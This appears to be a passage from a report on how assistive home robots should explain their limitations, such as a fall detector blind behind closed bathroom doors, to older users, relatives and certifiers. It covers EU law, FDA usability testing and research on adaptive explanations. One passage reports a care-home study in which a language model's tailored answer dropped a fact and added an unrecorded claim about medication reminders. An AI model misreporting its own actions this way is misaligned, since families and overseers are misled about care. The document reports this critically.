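| It misses falls behind closed doors | Miss rates with the door open, ajar and shut, and with the bathroom sensor working and dead; who did the falling; how far the true rates could be from the measured ones | Wear the pendant whenever the sensor's light is red |
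| It cannot tell whether she has swallowed a pill | How often the dispenser releases a wrong dose or none, and how often people drop or forget a tablet it has released | Ring the pharmacist before taking a tablet from anywhere else |

The certifier's column is full of numbers, and the user's has none. A number is worth giving the user if different values would change what she does. Suppose testers stage 100 falls under the bathroom sensor and it misses four. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The certifier may well want more trials before approving the robot for people who live alone. The user should wear her pendant when the light is red in either case, so that instruction can omit the range. The range would matter if she were thinking of giving up the pendant altogether, because she might accept one missed fall in a hundred but not one in ten.

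### How many users have to know

Once somebody has decided how many missed falls to accept, we can work backwards to how well users must understand the door's effect on the detector. The detector's test results alone don't establish this.

If 1,000 women who live alone use the cheaper robot, without the bathroom sensor, and fall once every two years on average, they have 500 falls a year. If three in ten happen in the bathroom and everyone shuts the door, the robot misses 150 of them. A certifier who accepts 30 missed falls a year would need the door to be open for the other 120, or 80% of bathroom falls. If nine in ten of the women who know that the robot misses falls behind a shut door leave it open, and everyone else shuts it, about 89% of all users have to know.

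The figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the few falls that the robot misses in plain view, but it can still show when to stop improving the manual. If only seven in ten of the women who know about the door leave it open, the robot will miss 45 falls a year even if every user knows. No explanation could then meet the target, and the maker would have to fit the sensor.

### When the robot warns and the person has to act

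Some of an assistive robot's safeguards work only if the user does something. Menon explains in *Considering human/machine interactions*, part of the University of York's guidance for social care, that designers of these robots aim to help people do things for themselves. The robot therefore warns its user that the oven is on or that she hasn't taken her medication, but she has to switch off the oven or take the tablet herself. The robot and the user share the job of reducing the risk, and the result depends on how willing she is to engage with the robot.

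Suppose the example robot could also watch the oven. If it detects 95% of the times she leaves the oven on and warns her, and she responds to 80% of the warnings, she responds in 76% of cases. Raising detection to 99% would increase this to 79%, while getting her to respond to 90% of the warnings would increase it to nearly 86%. A certifier who tested only whether the robot gives the warning would miss the larger weakness, which is that she doesn't respond to 20% of the warnings.

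Menon reports an experiment that showed a link between people's engagement and a robot's *social credibility*, meaning how well it follows the social norms of the place where it works, such as how often it should interrupt and how close it should come. If a robot loses credibility, its user may ignore it or switch it off. Menon compares this with drivers who wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning, even though they agreed it would help.

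Menon's remedy is a *disengagement threshold*. When the robot's credibility falls below it, the robot drops, delays or softens alerts that aren't critical to safety, such as offers of a drink. The user is then more likely to listen when it warns her that the oven is on. This is a good reason to keep the user's list of limitations short, because if the robot mentions the bathroom door every evening, she may lose patience and ignore a warning about the oven. Someone still has to decide which alerts are critical. An offer of a drink might matter a great deal to a user who tends to become dehydrated. Users should also know that the robot sometimes holds back reminders, or they may take its silence to mean that they needn't do anything.

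Warnings are especially easy to dismiss when they contradict what the user believes. In Menon's example, a robot warns a user about her oven, and she thinks, "I didn't leave the oven on." Pilots in a similar position have tried to debug their cockpit automation, and she might likewise start checking the robot instead of the oven. The robot could probably help by adding a fact she can verify, such as "The dial is at 180 degrees."

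For the bathroom, a robot should tell users about its cameras and blind spots, because even the most engaged user can't respond to an alert that never comes. This applies even if the explanation makes the robot seem like merely a device, which Menon also notes makes people more willing to switch it off.

### What EU machinery law provides for each reader

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes the first four steps of this derivation a legal duty. The maker must work out how people will use the machine and how they might foreseeably misuse it, identify the hazards, and estimate how severe and how probable the harm is. The maker must then reduce the risks in the same order as ISO 12100, with information for the user last. The manual must describe the remaining risks and the protective measures the user has to take. Instructions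 must be clear and understandable, but the regulation does not explicitly require the maker to test whether users understand them.

#### For the person at home

Recital 11 says that makers of machines that consumers might use should take account of the fact that a consumer "does not have the same knowledge of and experience in handling machinery". The same applies to machines that businesses normally use to provide a service to consumers, which seems to include home care. A recital explains the law and doesn't bind makers by itself. Recital 11 is also about design and construction, so it treats the consumer's lack of knowledge mainly as a reason to build a better machine rather than write a longer manual.

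Annex III sets the binding rules on instructions. For non-professional operators, the wording and layout must suit "the level of general education and acumen" that the maker can reasonably expect. That test fits older people rather badly, because a retired engineer of 82 may have plenty of both and still forget what the instructions say. A separate rule on ergonomics, which requires makers to adapt the controls and displays to operators' foreseeable characteristics, seems better suited to poor eyesight or memory.

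Other provisions would affect the example robot directly:

- Makers may supply the manual digitally, but a non-professional user must get the essential safety information on paper.
- The information needed to control the machine must not be so extensive that it overloads the operator.
- Sales literature must not contradict the manual on health and safety. An advertisement that promises "It calls for help if you fall" would arguably do so if the manual mentions closed doors.
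- Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must tell its operators comprehensibly what it is going to do and why. This would help when the arm is about to move, but not with a missed fall.

In February 2026, a European Parliament committee adopted a report on a proposal to amend this and other product laws, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* (2026). The committee wants to go further by having manufacturers present safety information in a form that consumers, including elderly people and those with limited digital skills, can access and understand. Consumers could also ask for printed instructions, by telephone if they prefer, for up to 24 months after buying a product.

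#### For the assessor

The technical documentation contains the risk assessment, the protective measures and remaining risks, drawings, test results and a copy of the user's instructions. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the maker must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how it was developed, tested and validated. National authorities can request the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance.

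The robot's limitations therefore appear in both sets of documents. The user's documents describe a remaining risk and what to do about it, while the assessor's describe a property of the system and the evidence for it. The table of the three limitations makes a similar division.

Under the European Union's rules, however, manufacturers are responsible for assessing their own machines, and an outside body takes part only for certain higher-risk categories, including machinery with self-evolving, machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. For a robot outside these categories, nobody independent has to check the maker's choice of limitations before the robot goes on sale.

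It is also unclear how far the regulation would cover the example robot. It excludes many household appliances, including those with Wi-Fi, because other EU laws cover them. Lawyers could dispute whether a robot that fetches cups is a household appliance. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury, and the maker might argue that the source of a bathroom fall is the wet floor, not the robot. But machinery must also be fit for its function, and a fall detector's function is to get help.

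The regulation as first printed was to apply from 14 January 2027. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) changed the date to 20 January 2027, which the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, also gives.

### Why a woman at home is not a "deployer"

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a rule on instructions that would suit the bathroom door case. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk AI system to come with instructions that state its accuracy, what could reduce it, and the foreseeable risks to health and safety. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the system works for particular groups, which might include people who use walking frames.

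But the instructions only have to be comprehensible to "deployers". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A woman who buys a robot for her own flat is therefore not a deployer. The Act also defines instructions for use as information that the provider gives to the deployer.

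The provider must still supply instructions. The exemption for private people in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* removes only the obligations they would otherwise have as deployers, and the Act leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place. The gap is in how clear the instructions must be. A provider could argue that it had complied by writing them for a care company's technical staff, even if the woman who opened the box couldn't follow them.

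If a care company supplies the robot, the company is the deployer and receives the instructions. The European Commission's *Recital 13* acknowledges that a system may affect people other than its deployer, but somebody at the company still has to tell the user about the robot's limitations.

#### The current timetable

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

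Article 13 will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational risk organisation, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation already refers to users and non-professional operators, so the Commission could close the gap for people at home by keeping those terms instead of copying "deployer" from Article 13, which would leave the gap in place.

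The Omnibus also clarifies what counts as a safety component, which is one of the routes to high-risk status. A component counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. Functions that only assist the user or add convenience don't serve a safety purpose. By this definition, the fall detector seems to qualify. The fetching arm may not, although it could if a fault made it dangerous. The law would then treat parts of one robot differently, as the derivation does.

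Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems so that people are told when they are interacting with one, according to the European Commission. The example robot would therefore probably have to tell its user that it is an AI system. No new rule would require its maker to explain the fall detector's accuracy until more than a year and a half later.

### How makers of medical devices test what people know

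Makers of medical devices that people use at home, such as injector pens and blood glucose meters, have a well-established method for the fifth step, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes in its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*.

The maker first identifies the *critical tasks*, those that could cause serious harm if the user did them wrongly or not at all. It then watches people carry out these tasks with the final product, including its real labels and manual. The setting should be realistic, and participants should get only the training that buyers would get, with no help during the test. If watching can't show whether a person knows something, such as when not to use the device, the testers ask open questions. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users should take part.

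The test has no pass mark. The testers record every error and near miss on a critical task and ask the person what happened. The maker then has to find the cause, judge how serious the harm could be and decide whether a better design, label or training would prevent the error. A device that 14 out of 15 people use correctly may still need changes if the fifteenth person's mistake could kill her and a clearer label would have prevented it. The FDA calls such mistakes "use errors" rather than "user errors" because the product may have caused them.

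For the example robot, a validation study might include these tasks:

| Critical task | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to get help in the bathroom | Turn the sensor's light red and ask her to go through her bedtime routine | She goes into the bathroom without her pendant |
| Avoiding a double dose | Give her an empty tray and a box of dummy tablets, and ask her to act as if she can't remember taking her dose | She takes a tablet from the box without ringing anyone |
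| Staying safe after a breakage | Ask what she would do if she heard a glass break in the kitchen | She says she would go straight in, in bare feet |

The maker would need at least three groups: older people with good memories, older people with mild memory problems, and relatives who help them. That makes 45 participants. Combining the first two groups could hide the fact that a warning works well for one and badly for the other.

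Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. But even if all 15 succeed, up to about 18% of users could fail, at 95% confidence. So a test of this size couldn't show that 89% of users know about the door. That would take 26 people who all got it right, or more if anyone got it wrong. It seems sensible to use small tests to improve the labels and a larger one to check the final figure.

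Forgetting is a bigger problem. The FDA recommends a gap between training and testing, which may be as short as an hour for some devices. The user of a home robot has to remember what the red light means for years and may not see it until the second winter. A maker could repeat the questions after a month and again after a year, or have the robot explain the light each time it comes on.

### Who should have to remember the door

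Makers can add warnings at little expense, and critics can fairly object that warnings shift responsibility to the person least able to bear it. A user with a worse memory needs the robot more and is less able to make up for its weaknesses. If she forgets the warning about the door and spends the night on the floor, the maker can point out to her family that the manual included that warning.

EU law limits how far a maker can use the instructions as an excuse. The Machinery Regulation defines intended use by reference to the instructions, so a maker could turn a shut door into misuse by writing "Leave the bathroom door open". But the maker must also design for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and shutting a bathroom door is easy to predict. The EU also requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors don't lead to hazardous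 situations.

Leaving out the warning wouldn't protect her, though. The robot would have the same blind spot, and she would be the only one who didn't know about it. If the maker tells her, she can keep her pendant, ask for the extra sensor or choose another robot. She can also keep shutting the door, perhaps because her son-in-law is staying and she cares more about her privacy than about a small reduction in risk. Advocates for disabled people call this freedom the *dignity of risk*, and she can exercise it only if she knows what the risk is.

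The objection is convincing about what a maker may count as protection, but it doesn't justify withholding limitations from the user. A maker should tell her, in words she can use, about every limitation that could seriously harm her. In its risk assessment, however, it should count a warning only as far as tests show that people act on it. For the 1,000 women with the cheaper robot, an untested warning would leave the estimate at 150 missed falls a year. If a test found that the warning led 60% of users to leave the door open, the estimate would fall to 60, still twice what the certifier would accept. The maker would therefore have to fit the sensor rather than write a sterner warning.

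The maker knows the machine, so it is best placed to list the limitations. But because it pays for the sensor, it shouldn't decide how many missed falls are acceptable. A certifier or regulator should decide that, after hearing from people of the user's age. The user then decides what to do with what she has learned. If she has dementia and can't retain the warning about the door, the certifier should assume that she will never remember it, and should approve the robot for people like her only if there is a working bathroom sensor or someone else has agreed to remember the warning for her.

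## Whether the depth should be fixed in advance or chosen in conversation

Once the limitations that a user must understand have been chosen, the maker still has to decide when to explain them and in how much detail. It could write one set of explanations for lay users, test it and put it in every robot. Or it could build a robot that adapts its explanations to the listener and the situation, as the top user level of IEEE 7001 describes.

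*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) argues that everyday users should get simplified explanations and developers detailed ones, and that the robot should vary the detail with the person's preferences and situation so that nobody is overloaded. The older couples who judged storyboards also wanted a short answer first and more on request. The advantages of a fixed text are that everyone gets the same facts and a certifier can read all of it before the robot goes on sale.

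A maker can also fix some sentences and let the others vary. Which ones it should fix depends on what the adjusting methods can do.

### One trip, described in different ways

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, describe a method for a robot that accompanies visitors and carries objects through university buildings. It turns the robot's route into English, with three settings:

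- *Abstraction* is the vocabulary. The four levels use map coordinates; distances, angles and times; left and right turns; and named places such as kitchens and corridors.
- *Specificity* is the amount of detail. A general picture covers the route in one piece, a summary has one piece for each floor, and a detailed narrative covers every straight stretch.
- *Locality* is the part of the route covered, which can be all of it, a region such as one floor, or the surroundings of one landmark.

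Together they allow 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 descriptions of the same trip. Suppose the example robot follows the woman from her armchair to the bathroom one evening and stops outside the closed door. It drives 3.2 metres to the living-room door, turns left, drives 4 metres along the hall, turns right and drives the last 0.8 metres. With rooms in place of floors, the program would work like this:

1. It selects the vocabulary for the chosen level of abstraction.
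2. It labels the points on the route with names from the robot's map, such as "armchair" and "hall".
3. It discards whatever lies outside the chosen part of the flat.
4. It divides the rest into one piece, one piece per room or one piece per straight stretch.
5. It fills in a sentence template for each piece and joins the sentences with "then".

| Abstraction | Locality | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
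| Coordinates | Whole flat | General picture | I went from (0, 0) to (4.0, 4.0) |
| Distances and times | Hall | General picture | I travelled 4 metres in 10 seconds in the hall |
| Turns | Whole flat | Detailed narrative | I went straight, then turned left and went straight, then turned right and went straight |
| Named places | Whole flat | Detailed narrative | I started from the armchair, then went through the living-room door, then took the hall, then reached the bathroom door |

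Rosenthal and colleagues ran all 36 settings on 24 routes and counted the words. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the other settings, and general pictures averaged 10 to 18. The settings change the length as intended, but nobody tested whether they help people understand the robot.

In their two worked examples, a researcher gets a long account full of corridors and landmarks, while a person walking beside the robot hears how many metres it travelled on the seventh floor and how many seconds it took. A single scale from lay to expert would hide this difference, which doesn't fit the idea that experts want numbers and lay people want words.

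All 36 accounts of the trip to the bathroom would be true, but none would mention that the robot can't see through the door. The method describes where the robot went, so more detail only adds distances and doorways. In *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, Selvaraj (2017) distinguishes description from explanation. "I reached here via the Fifth Avenue" is a description, and it becomes an explanation when the robot adds that this was the shortest path. Slides by Veloso (2017) list "Why are you late?" among the questions for such a robot, which an account of the route alone may not answer.

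The method also needs a labelled map. Selvaraj considers labelling by hand impractical for large environments, and he trained a program to recognise from a camera image which floor the robot had reached. An installer could label a small flat in a few minutes, but someone would still have to record that the robot fails to detect falls in the bathroom.

In a follow-up, *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization*, researchers studied how people ask for a different account and trained a language model to translate their requests into settings. Newer systems use large language models for the narration itself. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* reports that one of them, RONAR, made recovery from robot failures more efficient.

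### Which failure to report

The depth of a robot's explanation for a failure depends on how far down the task its program looks for the cause. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Allspaw and colleagues, 2019) surveys the research and uses picking up an object as its example. The robot has to locate the object, drive to it and grasp it. Grasping consists of reaching, grabbing and pulling the arm back, and reaching depends on *inverse kinematics*, the calculation of joint angles that would put the hand in the right place. If the calculation has no solution, the robot can't reach the object, so it can't grab it and the whole task fails.

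A robot can answer "What went wrong?" truthfully at different levels of detail. It would tell an expert operator "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found" and a bystander "I could not reach the object." Han and colleagues want the robot to store these levels with links between them, so that a person who finds the first answer insufficient can ask for the next.

"The cup is too far back on the shelf" would help the woman at home more than either sentence, because it would let her fix the problem. She can't do anything about joint angles, and "I could not reach the object" leaves her guessing whether to move the cup, the chair in front of it or the robot. The participant who had sent a robot for an orange similarly wanted to know about the obstacle.

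Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, tested step-by-step disclosure with a robot arm that sorted cubes. When something went wrong, the robot displayed only "Error occurred". Users who asked what the error was got a more precise statement, and those who asked why got the reason. Half of the ten participants corrected the error when the dialogue gave a short answer to "why", and eight of ten did when it gave a fuller one. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. In both versions, the opening message is a poor model for a home because the user has to ask for information the robot already has.

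### When an action is surprising

A robot could instead explain itself before anyone asks, but only when its behaviour is likely to puzzle the user. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) propose one algorithm to decide when to explain and another to decide what to include. In their example, a user asks a robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is nearer the table but drives to the dishwasher first.

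The first algorithm keeps a list, for each action, of the actions the user would expect to follow it. The list here includes going to the table but not going to the dishwasher, so the robot has to explain why it is going to the dishwasher. The algorithm then adds that action to the list, assuming the user will expect it next time. The lists can start empty, so that the robot explains everything once. Each user can have separate lists, because someone who walks in halfway through may need an explanation that the person who gave the order doesn't.

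The second algorithm selects the content:

1. It collects the conditions that led to the current plan and to the larger plans it belongs to. Here the important one is that the dishwasher is closed.
2. It looks ahead for the first action that will change one of these conditions, which is opening the door.
3. It reports the conditions and the actions up to that point.

In plain words, the result would be "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going over to open it." The robot leaves out what it will do with the cups afterwards, because the user already knows.

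Wang and colleagues based the algorithms on an online survey of 33 students, researchers and other academics aged 18 to 64. Participants saw a picture of a kitchen with a robot and read about an unexpected action in each of three to six scenarios. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across the 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If half of the participants wanted an explanation at one level of surprise, for example, about 77% would want one at the next. Wang and colleagues say people were three times as likely to want an explanation, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities.

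Participants also rated six explanations of each action:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The decisive circumstances | 4.38 |
| The decisive circumstances and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Its general goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

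Short explanations therefore came both first and last, so length matters less than whether the explanation includes the fact that made the difference.

This result can also support a fixed design, because one kind of explanation did best on average. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* by Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), 468 people online rated explanations of 28 actions by a domestic robot. The explanations gave the robot's goal, its belief about the situation, both, or neither. Those that gave both were rated the most useful overall. Users' characteristics affected the ratings, but some of them, such as a positive attitude towards the robot, went with higher ratings for every type of explanation, so they give no reason to choose a different type.

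The surprise algorithm has a serious gap for the example robot because it checks the robot's next action, and a missed fall involves no action. The maker would have to add another trigger, such as the woman shutting the bathroom door. The algorithm also treats an action as expected after one explanation, which is optimistic, since she may have been out of the room or without her hearing aid when the robot gave it. Wang and colleagues ran the algorithms only in a simulated household and didn't test them with users.

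### Does adapting help people?

The evidence is mixed. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) cites research in which interactive explanations improved people's understanding but took more time and reduced satisfaction, and other research in which adaptive explanations didn't consistently do better than non-adaptive ones. In the learning task of *Let people fail!* (2024), people who got adaptive explanations from a computer acted faster. They also decided faster in the test afterwards, but the researchers found no differences in the behavioural measures.

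Badly timed adaptation can be worse than none. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices, and participants preferred explanations that were always there to ones that appeared and disappeared at the wrong times. The paper recommends showing an explanation automatically when the AI may be wrong or the user is surprised or confused.

Letting the user choose the timing doesn't solve this. In *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, Stange and Kopp (2023) describe a study in which a social robot explained itself when asked. Participants hesitated to ask, even though the researchers had specifically instructed them to. Someone who hesitates to ask why a robot drove across the room is even less likely to ask about a fall that hasn't happened.

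### Four people ask the same question

In a care home, residents, relatives, nurses and technicians may ask a robot the same question but want different answers. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025), published in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, describes a system that gives different answers to residents, family members and technicians. Nurses appear only in the paper's introduction.

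The robot records each event together with its causes. When someone asks a question, a program identifies the event and guesses the person's role from the wording. For example, a question that mentions "my father" suggests the person is a relative. The program looks up the causes and puts them into a plain sentence. A small language model rewrites that sentence to suit the role and the question. About half of the questions used to train the program came from people at a retirement home in Málaga where a robot had worked.

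Thirty people, mostly staff of a university electronics department, compared four versions of each answer for four events and three roles. On average, 72% preferred the version that took account of both the role and the question. The participants were imagining being residents or relatives, so the result shows what engineers think such people would like.

One of the preferred answers also shows that adapting an explanation can change the facts it gives. A daughter asks why the robot is moving around her father's room. According to the record, the robot had finished a request, had notified the therapist of the user's need and was looking for something else to do. The answer that 87% preferred leaves out the therapist and adds that the robot might remind the father of his medication schedule, which the record doesn't mention. The daughter could conclude that the robot manages his medication.

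For the example robot, suppose several people ask why it didn't call for help on Tuesday, when the woman slipped in the bathroom. Their answers could differ like this:

| Who asks | What only this person needs | What everyone hears |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Wear your pendant in there, or leave the door open | I can't detect a fall behind a closed door |
| Her daughter, with permission | Your mother was in there for half an hour; please check that she has her pendant | The same |
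| A nurse | She mentioned a bruised hip, and nobody has examined it | The same |
| A technician | The detector was running and had no person in view from 22:10 to 22:40 | The same |

A language model could write the middle column. The maker should fix the right-hand one.

### What a relative may hear

The system in the care-home study recognised the role correctly for 76 of 90 new questions, or 84%, though the paper's conclusion gives 79%. At 84%, roughly one person in six would get an answer meant for somebody else. This would probably just confuse a resident who got a technician's answer, but a visitor who got an answer meant for a resident's daughter may learn something private.

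Better recognition wouldn't be enough, because anyone can say "my mother". The researchers suggest electronic ID cards or badges but warn that some relatives may not want the robot to identify them. They also argue that a robot shouldn't speak about a resident's physical or mental condition, especially in a common room where others can hear.

A badge can identify the daughter, but it can't show whether her mother wants her to know about the half-hour in the bathroom. When the robot arrives, the mother could choose which relatives may hear about falls, tablets and visitors, and she should be able to change her mind later without explaining herself to her daughter. If she can no longer make these choices, someone with legal authority has to make them for her.

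However, privacy is never a reason to hide the limitation, because the blind spot is a fact about the robot, not the woman. The robot can mention it to a neighbour. If the daughter has no permission, the robot can answer, "I can't discuss your mother's evening, but I never detect falls behind closed doors." The daughter then knows enough to ring her mother and ask about the pendant.

### A user who forgets

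A robot that adjusts to what people know has to estimate what they remember. The system by Gebellí and colleagues stores each fact it explains to a user, with the date. It estimates the chance that the user still knows the fact as P = e^(−λt), where t is the time since the explanation and λ is the rate of forgetting. Designers can choose a different λ for different types of user, such as older adults.

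The choice of λ makes a large difference. If a user has an even chance of remembering a fact after 30 days, λ is about 0.023 per day, and the estimated chance that she remembers it after a week is 85%. If another user has an even chance after three days, λ is about 0.23 per day, and the estimate after a week is 20%. The first user would get a much shorter explanation than the second.

In tests with simulated conversations, the best version of the system shortened explanations by 39% a week after the user had heard about the topic, and by 26% after a month. On topics the user had never heard about, it shortened them by only 2.5% and 4%. No real users took part, so nobody knows whether people would remember what the system assumed they would.

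Wrongly assuming that the user remembers about the bathroom door is worse than reminding her unnecessarily, because she may fall and lie on the floor all night. Setting λ by age would be crude, since an 82-year-old engineer may remember the door better than her daughter does. The robot could occasionally ask, "Would I notice if you fell in the bathroom?" and use her answer, which is better evidence of what she remembers than her age.

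The usual way of adapting explanations, which is to shorten them with repetition, is wrong for people with dementia. If a woman asks the same question five times in an afternoon, a robot that counts its explanations will tell her less each time, although her repeated question shows that she needs the whole answer again. Gebellí and colleagues also instruct their language model to mention when it gave an earlier explanation, if several weeks have passed. Hearing "I explained this to you last month" could hurt someone who is afraid of losing her memory. A short, complete, fixed answer would be kinder and probably safer.

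### What adaptation must not change

The wording can vary, but the woman has to know about the door before she first relies on the fall detector, so the robot or the installer must tell her on the first day, whether or not she asks.

Any shortened version of "I call for help if I see you fall" must keep "if I see you". The robot must not skip the warning because the woman seems tired or because her daughter finds it depressing.

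A light beside the bathroom door could stay red whenever the robot can't see inside. It would work at three in the morning without a conversation, and the robot could explain it as briefly or as fully as she likes. A spoken warning every night isn't necessary, and Menon's work on annoying alerts suggests it might lead her to switch off the voice.

### Certifying explanations that vary

A certifier can test a fixed warning on a group of older people and know that every buyer will get the same words. An adaptive robot that covered 20 topics for four kinds of listener at three lengths would have 240 answers to test. Testing each with 15 people, the FDA's minimum for a group of device users, would take 3,600 sessions. A language model may also word each answer differently every time, so buyers may hear sentences that the certifier never tested.

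Reading a sample doesn't seem to be a reliable way for an assessor to judge whether an explanation suits lay readers. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), people tried to identify the kind of reader for whom a language model had written an explanation. They recognised only 37% of the non-expert versions in a construction example and 23% in an agricultural one. A text may still suit lay readers even if nobody can tell that it was meant for them.

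The certifier has much less to do if an ordinary program, instead of the language model, supplies the safety sentences. The program could insert them word for word whenever a listed event occurs, such as the first closed door or a question about a missed call. The certifier would then test a few sentences on people and could use model checking to prove that the program always inserts them when it should.

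The model could still contradict a fixed sentence by adding "But don't worry, I'm always watching." The certifier therefore also has to sample the free part. As with the test falls, 3,000 varied answers without a contradiction would suggest a true rate below one in a thousand, as long as the test questions resemble those that people ask at home. Some questions should come from confused, frightened or stubborn users, and the certifier should repeat the test when the maker changes the model.

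The robot should also keep a record of what it told each person and when, under the same privacy rules as its other logs. After an accident, an investigator can check a printed manual to see what the woman had the chance to read, but if the robot adapts its explanations, only the record can show whether the robot ever told her about the door.
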